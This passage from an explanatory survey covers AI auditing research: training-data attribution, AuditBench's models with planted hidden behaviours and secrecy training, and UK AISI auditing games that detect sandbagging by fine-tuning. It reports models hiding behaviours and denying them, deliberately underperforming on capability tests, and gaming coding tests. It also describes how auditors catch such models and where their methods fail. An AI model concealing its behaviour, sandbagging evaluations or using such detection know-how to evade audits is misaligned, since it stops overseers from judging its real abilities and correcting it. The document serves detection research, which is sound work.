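Chang and colleagues explain the difference by examining the passages TrackStar retrieved. At least 62 percent of those from C4 mentioned all or part of the answer, often without stating the fact. Such passages can make the model more likely to give that answer to any question of the same kind. Other passages supported a guess. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name, which the model may have associated with Ethiopia. Some results were noise, such as a passage about a comics podcast for a question about Cadillac.

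However, the tail-patch test favors gradient methods. A training step moves the weights along the passage's gradient, so a method that selects passages whose gradients resemble the query's is close to predicting the test result. The test also measures which passages would change the model now, not which passages it originally learned from. If the model learned a fact early in training, training on another sentence that states it may have little effect.

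The size of the search also affects accuracy. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it chose among about 300 candidates per fact, but only 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct passage, so a perfect score is 1.

### Why later benchmarks disagree

BM25's advantage depends on the passage and the query sharing words. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reduced this overlap by replacing names in the supporting passages, for example Microsoft with Google. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BM25 then found 31 percent of the supporting passages in its top 50 results, while comparing gradients and comparing the model's hidden states each found 63 percent. The advantage over text search therefore came from using the model and did not require gradients.

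In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified a correctable weakness in gradient methods. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on invented facts, such as the constant output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each one. TRAK ranked the correct document first about 90 percent of the time when only one taught each fact, but when 50 did, it placed fewer than 10 percent of them in its top 50. BM25 did well throughout because the function names were distinctive search terms.

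One cause is the usual loss for a token, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth the size of the other. The better a model has learned a fact, the less the words that state it contribute to the document's score. Averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further.

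Each method found a larger share of the correct documents, by 35 to 72 percentage points, when it used log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Yu and colleagues also tested the new loss on an existing benchmark by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. At the largest removal, taking out the documents TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy on the facts by 40 percent with the new loss, compared with 8 percent with the old one. Retraining gives stronger evidence of causation than a tail-patch because it shows what the model fails to learn without the documents.

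Even with better gradients, the text that states a fact won't always be the text that teaches it to a model. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half if it was relatively rare. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. Some relevant sentences may have escaped the filter, but models can also infer an answer from related facts or guess it from how often a name appears.

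The researchers then applied K-FAC to facts that only the first model had learned. Of the ten sentences it ranked highest for each fact, 66 percent mentioned only one half of the fact and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of these sentences may not have been influential. Scaling gradients to equal length, which had helped TrackStar a lot, also inflated the scores of fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

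An auditor can't assume that a search requiring little compute will find the same examples as a compute-intensive influence function. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models, grouping them by whether they used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate embedding model or word overlap. They tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same group. Between groups, it passed 65 percent only for word overlap and embeddings, neither of which uses the model under investigation. The study measures agreement, so it does not show which group is right.

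### Using activations to filter the data

A classifier that reads only the text can compete with gradient methods at finding harmful examples before a model is trained on them. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. When they added safe refusals of harmful requests, the detection score of LESS, a gradient method applied to a small Llama model, fell from 0.70 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. The score of WildGuard, a text classifier, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. LESS often flagged the refusals as unsafe because their style was similar to that of the unsafe examples.

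A text classifier can miss training examples that look harmless but change the model's character. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find such examples using activations. A persona vector is the difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait, such as insincere flattery, and when it does not. The researchers used these vectors to estimate how much each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, would strengthen a trait if a model trained on it.

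The researchers checked the estimates by fine-tuning models on the highest-scoring conversations, the lowest-scoring ones, and a random selection. The highest-scoring conversations strengthened the trait more than the random ones, and the lowest-scoring ones generally weakened it. The pattern held even after another language model had filtered out conversations that openly showed the trait. The filter missed, for example, romantic role-play requests, which activated the flattery vector, and answers to vague questions, which made the fine-tuned model more likely to invent facts.

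This method needs activations and the candidate data, but no gradients. It predicts how training on that data would change the model, and fine-tuning can test the prediction. It does not identify which past examples shaped the character of a finished model.

### Inferring the training topic from activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used activations to infer the subject of a model's fine-tuning data. They studied 33 model organisms, including models trained on false facts about baking, models trained on risky financial advice, and the taboo-word models of Cywiński and colleagues.

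Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and computed the difference between their middle-layer activations. They averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions and decoded the averages into words, using the logit lens and a related method. They also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. With this change, the model trained on baking facts wrote about baking a cake when asked for a joke.

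An agent built on GPT-5 used these results to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. Competing agents could only chat with both versions of the model.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Broad topic found (grade 2 or more) | Specific details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
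| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This large advantage for white-box access depends on how narrow the fine-tuning was. When every training example concerns the same topic, a model can reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text kept the agents' average grade at or below 2. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that model organisms made by narrow fine-tuning may be unrealistic test cases for interpretability. The chat-only agents saw no logits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage required activations.

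### Data access as a separate dimension

The black-to-white scale describes access to a model. Access to its training data, which Casper and colleagues place outside the box, varies independently.

| Method | Training data needed | Model access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword and semantic search | Full text | None |
| OLMoTrace | Full text | Outputs |
| Persona-vector filter | The examples to be checked | Activations |
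| Influence functions | Full text | Weights and gradients |
| Activation differences | None | Activations before and after fine-tuning |

Access to the training data and access to the model can't replace each other. Cen and Alur point out that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture and training settings, so an auditor can't establish a model's behavior from its data alone. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. An evaluator who can only query the model may struggle to find it even with the full training dataset.

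For closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude, only the developer has the full training data, and outsiders depend on what it agrees to share. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, evaluators learn which topics and sources the developer excluded. At the middle level, they learn what fraction of the data could help someone cause harm. At the highest level, they receive a detailed breakdown and can run controlled searches on the data. These searches would allow keyword matching, but influence functions would also require the developer to compute gradients or provide the weights. Customers of a company's fine-tuning service have all the fine-tuning examples but can't access the gradients.

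Open weights alone are not enough to trace a model's behavior to its full training data, because the developers of most open-weight models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, have not released that data. Outsiders can apply influence functions to these models only with data they have, such as their own fine-tuning set. If the developer has also published the version from before fine-tuning, an auditor can compare the two versions' activations instead. An auditor without the data can also use user persona sampling to learn what kind of conversations a model trained on. Only fully open models such as OLMo let an outsider with enough compute use every method in the table on the complete training data.

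## Thirteen tool sets tried on models with hidden behaviors

Most studies test a few auditing techniques on a task of their own, so the techniques are hard to compare across studies. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave one automated auditor thirteen sets of tools and had it investigate the same 56 models with each. The auditor did best with tools that work through text alone, but those tools differed from the white-box ones in other ways besides the access they needed.

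### Fourteen behaviors, each planted four ways

The 56 models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment, appear in almost every conversation. Others need a trigger. For example, one model leans toward Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

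The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. In transcript distillation, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. A model trained on these documents behaves as they describe when its system prompt identifies it as PRISM-4.

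Many of the models then admitted their behavior when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9 percent. To make the models more secretive, the researchers collected confessions and had another model rewrite them as replies that didn't reveal the behavior. They trained one version of each model on the rewritten replies with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate examples, and another with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO suppressed confessions more than SFT did. The full set has 56 models, covering fourteen behaviors, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training.

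On average, 11.2 percent of the pairs used to train the first KTO models had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. As a result, the models sometimes finished a reply and went on to write the user's next message. This could have distorted the comparison, since having a model write the user's turn is one of the techniques being tested. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. The success rates below come from the repeated experiments unless noted.

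A behavior that a model rarely shows is hard to find with any tool. In scenarios designed to bring out the planted behavior, all the Llama models showed it more strongly than the original Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) later reported weaker results for smaller versions built on Qwen3 14B. Only 7 of 13 showed their behavior in more than half of their replies to trigger prompts and did so clearly more often than the original Qwen.

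### The investigator agent

In a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams detected a model's hidden objective to exploit flaws in its reward system, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Human auditors can investigate a model only once before they know the answer, whereas an automated auditor can start afresh as often as the researchers like.

The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Every tool set lets it set a system prompt, send messages and continue a conversation, and adds at most one further tool. The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting what the tools return, and then submits up to ten guesses. Another model judges whether any of the guesses describes the planted behavior. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool set, for a total of 896 investigations per tool set.

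| Tool set | What it adds to ordinary chat | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Nothing | Replies |
| Prefilling | The agent writes the start of a reply | Text, with control of the assistant's turn |
| User persona sampling | The model writes a user's message | Text, with control of the turn markers |
| Text completion | The model continues plain text | Text, with no turn markers |
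| Scaffolded versions of the last three (three tool sets) | Results from 20 or 100 inputs written by a helper model | The same as the unscaffolded versions |
| Petri | Records of 50 automated conversations | Replies |
| Steering vectors (two tool sets) | A second reply, generated with altered activations | Activations, with permission to change them |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Active features on 50 fixed prompts | Activations |
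| Logit lens | Middle-layer predictions on 50 fixed prompts | Activations and the output matrix |
| Activation oracle | Descriptions of activations on 50 fixed prompts, written by a model trained for the task | Activations |

In text completion, the agent might supply "INTERNAL MEMO:" and let the model write the rest. The secrecy training taught the models what to avoid saying as an assistant, so it may have less effect on a memo, which isn't written in the assistant's voice.

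With the scaffolded tools, the agent doesn't have to write every input itself. A helper model, also Claude Haiku 4.5, writes a varied batch of memos, half-finished replies or conversations, and the investigated model continues each one for up to 128 tokens. The agent can suggest what the helper should explore, and then reads all the inputs and outputs together.

The scoring is generous, since the agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. The agent also knows that the researchers planted a behavior. Two of the 14 behaviors, flattery and deference to users, would probably appear on a list of common complaints about chatbots. In the discussion under the post announcing *AuditBench*, a reader who had asked the researchers why ordinary chat did so well gave the ten guesses as one reason. Another was that secrecy training worked on many behaviors but not at all on others. Even a model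 that no longer admits to flattering people can still flatter them in every reply.

### Success rates with and without a helper

The agent found the planted behavior in 35.5 percent of its investigations using only ordinary chat. Prefilling, user persona sampling and text completion made little difference unless a helper model wrote the inputs.

| Way of sampling the model | Agent writes the inputs | Helper writes the inputs |
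|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | Not tested |
| Prefilling | About the same as chat | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling | About the same as chat | 53.2% |
| Text completion | About the same as chat | 58.0% |

White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then taught secrecy by SFT. They raised the success rate from 40.2 percent with chat to 46.9 percent. But on the KTO models, white-box tools did worse than chat, by an average of 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for transcript-trained ones.

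The improvement on the easiest models may be slightly inflated because the researchers used six of those 14 models when choosing tool settings, such as how strongly to steer and which SAE features to discard. They tested the settings on 12 models in total, all with SFT secrecy training, and did not use the KTO models.

The kind of model mattered more than the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tool sets, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of investigations of the easiest models and 22.2 percent of those of the hardest, which were trained on transcripts and then with KTO. On the hardest models, nine of the twelve added tools scored below chat, and the best beat it by only 2.1 percentage points, or about five more successes in 224 investigations. The scaffolded tools' high overall scores therefore come from the other three groups of models.

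The way the researchers made the models helped text completion in particular. Half of the models had trained on documents about PRISM-4's behavior, so when they continue a plain document, they may reproduce that training text. Sheshadri and colleagues also link the tool's success on these models to their training format. A real model that learned a bad behavior because training rewarded it might never have trained on a description of that behavior. The researchers say they don't know which of their four kinds of model best represents future systems, and they advise testing tools on all of them.

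### Opposition to AI regulation

One of the document-trained models with SFT secrecy training gives skeptical answers about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE.

The SAE helped the agent find a topic to ask about. The SAE features active on general questions about the model's hidden goals included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. The agent then asked the model about AI policy in ordinary chat and found that it was biased against regulation of AI but not of other fields. Interpretability appears to have revealed something that questioning had missed.

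The SAE revealed a behavior that this agent usually missed in ordinary chat, but text alone could reveal it too. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 investigations with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, a difference too small to mean anything.

The topic may also have been unusually easy to find in the activations because this model had trained on 40,000 documents about one behavior. Minder and colleagues found the topic similarly easy to find in the narrowly fine-tuned models they studied. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so it is a weak test of how well any of those tools would work on an unfamiliar model.

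### Favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers

Another behavior is harder to find because it depends on who is asking. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, so an auditor who never claims to work there will see nothing unusual. Chat rarely exposed the behavior, and none of the white-box tools helped.

Only scaffolded user persona sampling found it reliably. Among models with SFT secrecy training, it succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of the document-trained model and in 14 of 16 for the transcript-trained model. When the model had to write users' messages, the users it wrote introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent noticed the pattern, posed as employees of different AI companies, and compared how the model treated them.

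Surprisingly, the transcript-trained model learned enough about the users in the transcripts to imitate them. When the researchers planted the behavior, they computed the loss only on the assistant's messages, so that stage of training did not directly teach the model to write like the users. The model's imitation of the users gives some support to the original argument for user persona sampling.

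The technique worked here because the trigger was a fact about the user. It would be less suitable for a behavior that depends on something users seldom mention. The white-box tools were unlikely to find the behavior because the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle all ran on general questions about hidden goals. If a model tracks whether it is talking to someone from Anthropic, the most obvious place to look for this is a conversation with such a person.

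### The tool-to-agent gap

Running full investigations is expensive, so the researchers also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a model reads a tool's output and makes ten guesses about the planted behavior. In another, a model that knows that behavior judges whether each piece of output would point an auditor toward it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, a mismatch that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Hindsight may explain part of the gap in the second test, because a judge who knows the answer can recognize clues more easily.

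One cause of the gap is that the agent underuses or misuses its tools. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed some behaviors in document-trained models, but the agent with the plain version succeeded on those behaviors only about 15 percent of the time. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway, so the prefill did little to draw out hidden behavior.

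Tools can also mislead the agent. Petri is an auditing program that holds many conversations with a model and selects the strangest and most worrying. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised. Steering a model toward honesty caused a similar problem, because the steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have. On the easiest models, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points compared with chat, and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

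Even a good clue may not lead to the right guess. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. Text-based clues can fail too. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents mistook this for flattery.

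The success rates therefore depend on both how much information each tool provides and how well Claude Haiku 4.5 uses it. A more capable agent might call text completion more often without a helper, or recognize what the programming features meant. The researchers expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve, but they do not test how much of the gap would remain with a stronger agent.

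### The missing comparisons

Scaffolded text tools rank above white-box tools, but only the text tools had a helper that wrote inputs. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle each returned one fixed set of results, and the agent couldn't request readings on its own conversations. Steering did accept the agent's messages, but the agent had to write each one itself. A language model helped by removing uninformative SAE features, but only after the researchers had chosen the prompts.

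Scaffolding also gave the agent far more material to read. A single request could return 100 samples of the model's writing, each up to 128 tokens long, for a total of up to 12,800 tokens. None of this counted toward the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens. To get 100 replies through ordinary chat, the agent would have to write 100 messages.

The scaffolded tools beat chat by 16 to 22.5 points, while the same techniques without a helper did no better than chat, so the helper was necessary for the improvement. It may also have been sufficient, but the researchers did not test a helper that wrote 100 varied questions and returned the model's ordinary replies. If such a tool had scored near 50 percent, prefilling and the other special ways of sampling would have added little, whereas a score near 35 percent would have meant they were essential.

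Petri comes closest to this missing test. It ran each of 106 scenarios three times on every model, with conversations of up to 15 turns, and passed the 50 most suspicious transcripts to the agent. The agent did about as well overall with Petri as with chat alone, although it found different behaviors, especially those that develop over several turns. This suggests that running many automated conversations is not enough to improve the agent's overall results. But most of Petri's standard scenarios give a model an opportunity for sabotage, which has little to do with the 14 planted behaviors. The agent also couldn't direct Petri with a hint, although it could do so with the scaffolded tools. So Petri's result is only partial evidence of how well scaffolded chat would have done.

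A fair test of white-box tools would also need a helper, which could write 100 conversations on different subjects, some with users who mention their employers, and return the SAE features or oracle descriptions for each. Such a tool might also give the agent too much irrelevant detail, as some existing tools did. The benchmark shows that these white-box tools did worse than scaffolded text tools, but without that experiment it can't show how much of the difference is due to reading activations instead of text.

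### Current tools and the wider class

One reader of the *AuditBench* post considered the results a serious setback for interpretability as an auditing method. White-box tools lost much of their value after secrecy training, as text-based ones did, even though the training had targeted only the models' outputs. A small test of another white-box method had a similar result. *NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* used a network that translates activations into sentences and had a model guess the behavior from them. With one way of choosing which activations to translate, the score fell from 0.40 without secrecy training to 0.31 after SFT and zero after KTO. The test used only five runs per model, and by a different measure some evidence survived KTO.

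Another reader replied that the results count mainly against the current tools and the idea that researchers have made much progress with them. White-box methods are a very broad class, and much better ones may exist. The reader accepted that the results should lower expectations for similar new tools, since researchers have already put considerable effort into that kind of tool. This reading seems reasonable, particularly because the benchmark left out some white-box methods that had worked elsewhere.

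None of the thirteen sets included a tool that compares the investigated model with the original Llama, such as the activation differences that Minder and colleagues used. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes a related method that compares the two models' weights and isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed them. Both methods require a copy of the model from before the behavior appeared.

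A later tool that needs the weights beat the scaffolded tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with almost 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each fine-tuned to have a known behavior, and trained one small set of additional weights, the adapter, that made these copies describe their own behavior when asked. With the adapter attached to the AuditBench models, the investigator agent succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best earlier white-box tool. These figures apparently predate the correction of the KTO models, so they aren't comparable with the 58.0 percent for scaffolded text completion.

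The adapter changes the model's weights, but the auditor learns about the behavior by reading text. Unlike the other tools, the adapter had been trained on hundreds of models with planted behaviors, which gave it an advantage. Its main weakness is that it often reports behaviors from its own training that the investigated model doesn't have, and a score that allows ten guesses largely hides these false reports.

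## Fine-tuning as a test for deliberate underperformance

Auditors can also fine-tune a model to find out whether it is sandbagging, which means hiding an ability, usually by deliberately doing badly on a test. AI safety researchers worry about sandbagging because developers choose safeguards based on tests for dangerous abilities. A model that failed such a test on purpose could be released with too few safeguards.

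*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held that year by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, to see whether auditors could catch sandbagging models. The auditors did badly, but the contest showed that fine-tuning can restore a hidden ability even when the result doesn't prove that the model was hiding it.

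### Five models and two phases

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose five tests, which covered reasoning, coding, science questions, computer-security puzzles and tic-tac-toe. They trained two models to hide their ability unless given a secret trigger, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. The other three were benign. Some models of both kinds also had odd habits, so that the auditors couldn't treat every oddity as a sign of sandbagging.

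The auditors, called the blue team, could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be benign, but not with the other four. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes. In the second, they had 80 more and could also fine-tune the models. They did not learn their first-phase results before the second phase began. To win, they had to give each sandbagger at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50 percent, with clear evidence for every accusation.

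| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, phase one | Probability of sandbagging, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbags only on security puzzles | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
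| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling every model benign. These counts are a crude measure, however, because in the second phase the team gave Maple and Oak the same probability, which was right for one and wrong for the other. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the team exaggerated its probabilities to meet the thresholds for winning. The team's correct verdict on Oak in the first phase was partly based on a mistake, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's reasoning scores, which were honest.

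### Transcripts, prompts and probes

The blue team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts in the first phase. Reading transcripts had worked fairly well in a practice round with simpler models. One of the two sandbaggers made mistakes that looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two, and the team raised no false alarms. In the final round, Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model that wasn't sandbagging. The team found nothing suspicious and recommended deploying only Cedar out of the five models.

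Harmless behavior, on the other hand, could look like evidence of sandbagging. An automated transcript reader thought Baobab's accuracy of 49.9 percent on the science questions was suspiciously close to half. Yew was a copy of the trusted Llama model, which the team already knew to be benign, with 300 extra layers that did nothing. The team expected better performance from a model of that size and became almost certain that Yew was sandbagging.

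Transcript reading did reveal one behavior the red team had missed. In one of 3,200 tic-tac-toe transcripts, Maple spoke as a melodramatic character who threatened to break out of a "virtual dungeon". The researchers concede that Maple may not be fully benign.

The team also tried 16 system prompts, including psalms and instructions to do badly, and looked for surprising improvements. Benign models often improved as much as the sandbagging models. When Maple was given an example of a successful game, its success rate at tic-tac-toe rose from 5 to 48 percent, which the team took as strong evidence of sandbagging. But the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

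The probes gave the best lead of the first phase. The team trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. The team didn't trust this result enough to act on it, and had some reason to be cautious. Baobab's double negatives set off its probe. Oak also used double negatives, and its probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the trigger had restored its ability. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger set.

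After the game, the researchers used user persona sampling to continue the test transcripts. They expected sandbaggers to generate suspicious users more often than benign models, but the rates were about the same. In *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary on the results, Taylor and Bloom suggest that the sandbaggers probably didn't think of themselves as sandbagging. The technique had worked well on models that had a specific fact to reveal, such as the user's gender, and the sandbaggers may have had no such fact.

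Results from a sparse autoencoder were also inconclusive. Features related to programming errors and hedging were unusually active in both sandbaggers, which the red team had made from Llama 3.3 70B. But on the same tests, the original Llama's most active feature was related to refusing unethical requests, even though the model had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

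### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single solved problem. For each test, it chose a question that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, consistently answered correctly and the investigated model consistently got wrong. It trained the investigated model on Claude Opus 4's solution up to 64 times, saved several versions during training, and kept the one that scored highest on the whole test.

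One solved problem contains too little information to teach a model a subject, so if fine-tuning on one sharply raises the model's score on many other problems, the model probably had the ability already. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested this idea on models with deliberately hidden abilities. A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning took a few hundred demonstrations. If the demonstrations were often wrong, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning the most widely adopted approach to recovering hidden abilities.

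Cedar improved strongly, and the blue team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 percent. The team also became less suspicious of Maple. But it ran out of time before training any model on the security puzzles or tic-tac-toe, and it never trained Yew. Oak sandbagged only on the security puzzles. The team trained Oak on reasoning and coding problems, saw no improvement on the puzzles, and wrongly lowered its estimate that Oak was sandbagging from 93 to 49 percent.

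When the researchers trained Oak on one solved security puzzle after the game, its score rose from 28 to 64 percent. On every test where Cedar or Oak had been sandbagging, training on one demonstration raised the model's score to at least the level it reached with the secret trigger.

Training on something other than the test itself was less reliable. Training on a solved science question raised Cedar's score on the security puzzles by 17 points, but no comparable training worked on Oak, which had no lost performance to recover on the other tests. The trusted Llama model, which was not deliberately underperforming, gained 10 points in reasoning after training on a single coding problem. Training the models to stop refusing requests, which had exposed hidden abilities in earlier studies, raised no model's scores here and often lowered them.

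### Why a large gain does not prove sandbagging

An auditor who fine-tunes a model sees one number, the change in its score. That number has two parts:

gain = concealed ability + other improvement

The second part can include learning the expected answer format, using tools correctly, or recovering skills that earlier fine-tuning damaged. It can also include luck, because the team kept the best of several versions. Only someone who knows the secret trigger can separate the two parts. Scores in this table are percentages, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

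| Model and test | Before | After | Gain | Concealed ability | Other improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, security puzzles | 31 | 59 | 28 | 27 | 1 |
| Cedar, reasoning | 75 | 92 | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Cedar, science | 37 | 54 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Cedar, coding | 44 | 53 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Oak, security puzzles | 28 | 64 | 36 | 13 | 23 |
| Baobab, science | 55 | 65 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Yew, science | 26 | 35 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
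| Trusted Llama, reasoning | 61 | 71 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | 28 | 98 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Cedar gained 9 points in coding, where it was concealing a little, and Yew gained as much in science without concealing anything. Baobab gained 10 points in science, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. A benign model also had the largest gain in the table, because the single tic-tac-toe demonstration was a winning sequence of moves and so contained enough to teach the task.

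Oak was sandbagging, but by much less than its gain suggested. Even with the trigger, Oak solved only 41 percent of the security puzzles, compared with 57 percent for the original Llama 3.3 70B. The red team's training had apparently damaged this skill as well as hiding part of it, and training on the demonstration repaired the damage and recovered the hidden part. The original model reached 63 percent after training on the same demonstration, almost exactly Oak's final score.

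An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to separate the two parts. They can give every model a demonstration and use the higher score, and it doesn't matter if an honest model also improves. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues more broadly for changing weights or activations during evaluations, because tests that vary only the input can underestimate what a model could be made to do. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend that developers focus for now on removing possible sandbagging.

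Detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out. Raising the model's test score would not reveal or correct that other deception.

### Changing the weights and reading the answers

The Institute's summary puts training-based methods in a separate category from black-box and white-box methods, which avoids the disagreement over where fine-tuning belongs. The auditor changes the weights but examines only the answers. The test requires a correct demonstration to train on and a way to score the results. A company's fine-tuning service could give the auditor enough access, if it accepted the demonstration.

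A successful result supports the behavioral claim that a small amount of training is enough to make the model do much better. It doesn't show which layers suppressed the ability or how. It also can't distinguish deliberate underperformance from a failure of ordinary methods to bring out the ability.

Random changes to the weights have the same weakness. After the game, the researchers added noise to Cedar and Oak, hoping to disrupt whatever was lowering their scores. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tests with sandbagging and 1.04 times on tests without it. The improvement depended on how far a model's score had fallen below the original Llama's, whether or not the red team had intended the drop.

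Editing activations can reveal more about the mechanism. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied eleven models that had been made to hide capabilities. In each of a few layers, they set the activations along one direction to the values found when the same model answered honestly. This recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden accuracy on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. When they varied the strength of the edit in one model, accuracy stayed low until the activations passed a threshold, then rose sharply.

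This gives a partial account of the internal computation, which fine-tuning does not. However, Le and colleagues used each model's trigger to obtain the honest activations, and a real auditor would not have that trigger. Their edits also failed on a model with another kind of concealment. An auditor with enough access to edit activations can usually fine-tune the model anyway, as *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges about its own edits.

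Fine-tuning can also test whether a model would sandbag if it had a reason to. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers present a harmless data-analysis test as a check for dangerous abilities. They then fine-tune the model on invented documents that support this claim and see whether its score falls, which would be a warning sign. They don't need to know in advance how well the model could do.

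### Planted and real sandbagging

The game involved ten models, including the five in the practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often any method would succeed. All four sandbaggers came from the same Llama model. The blue team was also short of time. Taylor and Bloom think fine-tuning might have been enough to win if the team had had longer and other methods had not already misled it.

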